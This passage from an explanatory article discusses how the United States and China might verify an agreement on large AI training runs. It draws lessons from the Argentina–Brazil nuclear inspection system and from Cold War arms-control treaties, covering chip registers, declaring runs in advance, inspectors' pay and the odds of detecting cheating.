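| | Argentina and Brazil | United States and China |
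|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips, and the hours each chip has worked |
| Secrets a visit could expose | Centrifuge design | Weights, training methods, customers' data and military work |
| Warning before cheating pays | Probably several years around 1990 | About a month, if 10,000 hidden chips can break the limit |
| Undeclared sites | Largely outside the inspections | Hard to find below about 10,000 chips, or above that if well hidden |
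| Experts' contacts | Two small industries in touch since at least 1974 | Academics meet, but company engineers compete |

Secrecy looks like the easiest of these problems to solve by copying Argentina and Brazil. At Resende, Brazil kept its centrifuges behind screens, and inspectors learned what they needed from the pipes around them. The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed similarly records what crosses the boundary and leaves the chips alone. But inspectors can measure the uranium in a pipe directly, whereas they can learn nothing from a hash until somebody checks the file it came from.

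Daley points out that even harmless-looking records, such as regular reports on chip use, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

The difference in warning time is more serious. A state that diverts uranium still has to enrich it and build a device, so inspectors may find the material before the device is finished. Once a state completes a forbidden training run, it already has the model and can copy it. In Daley's words, late detection "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors would therefore need to monitor large data centres continuously, whereas ABACC monitors only a few reactors that way.

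The two countries' AI experts already have some contact with each other. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 meeting in Venice where prominent Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, discussed the need for verification. But the people who know most about frontier training work for companies that don't want to share their methods with each other, let alone with a foreign government.

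### A promise to warn

Daley proposes that two rival states agree to declare large training runs in advance. This is less ambitious than a limit, because neither state would have to stop training. A joint secretariat would compare tamper-evident records with lists of chips and ask for access if the records and lists did not match.

He thinks the idea could appeal to both sides if they expect development to continue, if neither believes a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and if rushing to catch up after a surprise would hurt them more than secrecy would help. A simple calculation shows why a lasting monopoly would ruin the bargain. Suppose a state gains 3 when it surprises its rival with a new model and loses 5 when it is surprised, 3 from falling behind and 2 from the emergency effort to catch up. If each state causes half the surprises, each loses an average of 1 per surprise,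 so both would be better off declaring their training runs. A leader that expected to cause 80 per cent of them would gain an average of 1.4 and would prefer secrecy. It would agree to declare its runs only if it expected to cause no more than five-eighths of the surprises.

If leads lasted longer, so that a surprise gained 10 for the rival that caused it and set the other back by 12, the largest share of surprises a rival could expect to cause and still agree to inspections would fall to about 55 per cent. Rivals must therefore be more evenly matched to agree when leads are more valuable. The United States is ahead by some months, so it would probably expect to cause most of the surprises. It would agree only if it thought leads were short-lived or if it wanted something else from China.

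Argentina and Brazil gave each other a milder form of notice about enrichment in the 1980s, after the work had succeeded. The kind of agreement Daley describes would require notice beforehand.

Such an agreement could still fail if the rivals disagreed about how much inspection is enough. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects the same dispute over AI and fears that it would escalate. A state worried about spying would release less data, its rival would grow more suspicious and demand more access, and that demand would make the first state worry more about spying.

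### Which parts of ABACC could be copied

Joint accounting would be the easiest part of the Argentine-Brazilian system to copy. The United States and China could keep a common register of chips, jointly own the cameras and seals, and take turns leading a small secretariat without revealing how anyone trains a model.

Cross-national inspectors could count chips and check seals too. Borrowing engineers from their ordinary jobs, as ABACC does, might also solve the problem of pay. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A company could lend an engineer for a few weeks. But the engineer would then return to a competitor of the company inspected, so the closer an inspection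 came to code and weights, the less anyone would want a borrowed expert to do it.

A third-party check would be harder to arrange, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation that would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Such an organisation would be useful to other countries, which face the same danger and could not rely on two powers to report each other. For the most secret checks, the neutral data centre might serve as the third party, provided both states could examine its programs. They would also have to agree where to put it, since the host could seize it if relations collapsed.

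Other features of ABACC seem to have worked because neither state was strongly tempted to cheat. Its budget is small, its commission has no rule for breaking a tied vote, and its members tolerate a large gap in the search for undeclared sites. Under the AI figures given earlier, inspectors would need to catch 5 of every 11 violations if the shared hazard motivated the agreement, or 9 of every 11 if an inducement motivated it.

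In theory, the six methods that Baker and colleagues propose could reach even the higher figure. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, the six together would have an 88 per cent chance. But at a hidden site full of older chips with no devices attached, only the three methods that rely on people would be left, and the chance would fall to 66 per cent. It would probably be lower, because a state that had picked loyal staff would defeat both whistleblowing and interviews.

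### Inspecting before trusting

Scher and Thiergart argue that verification makes cooperation possible even between states that distrust each other deeply. By that argument, Washington and Beijing would not first have to build the kind of trust that Argentina and Brazil built after the dam settlement. Cold War inspections support this. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The United States and the Soviet Union had far more to fear from each other than Argentina and Brazil did.

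Inspections can also start small. Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced a weaker one. Washington and Moscow, for example, allowed inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones, which mattered more to them.

Inspection can therefore begin before rivals trust each other, but both sides must want the agreement it serves. Daley accepts that no monitoring system can create that shared interest. Inspections also may not survive a political crisis. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia halted inspections in August 2022 under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the limits, but neither could check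 the other's compliance as well as before.

A trial would not need an agreed limit. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the negotiators of the 1996 test-ban treaty later used their work. Daley wants something similar for AI, in much shorter cycles. The United States and China could each open one ordinary commercial data centre, let the other country's technicians count the chips and try out the recording devices, and have its own engineers try to cheat.
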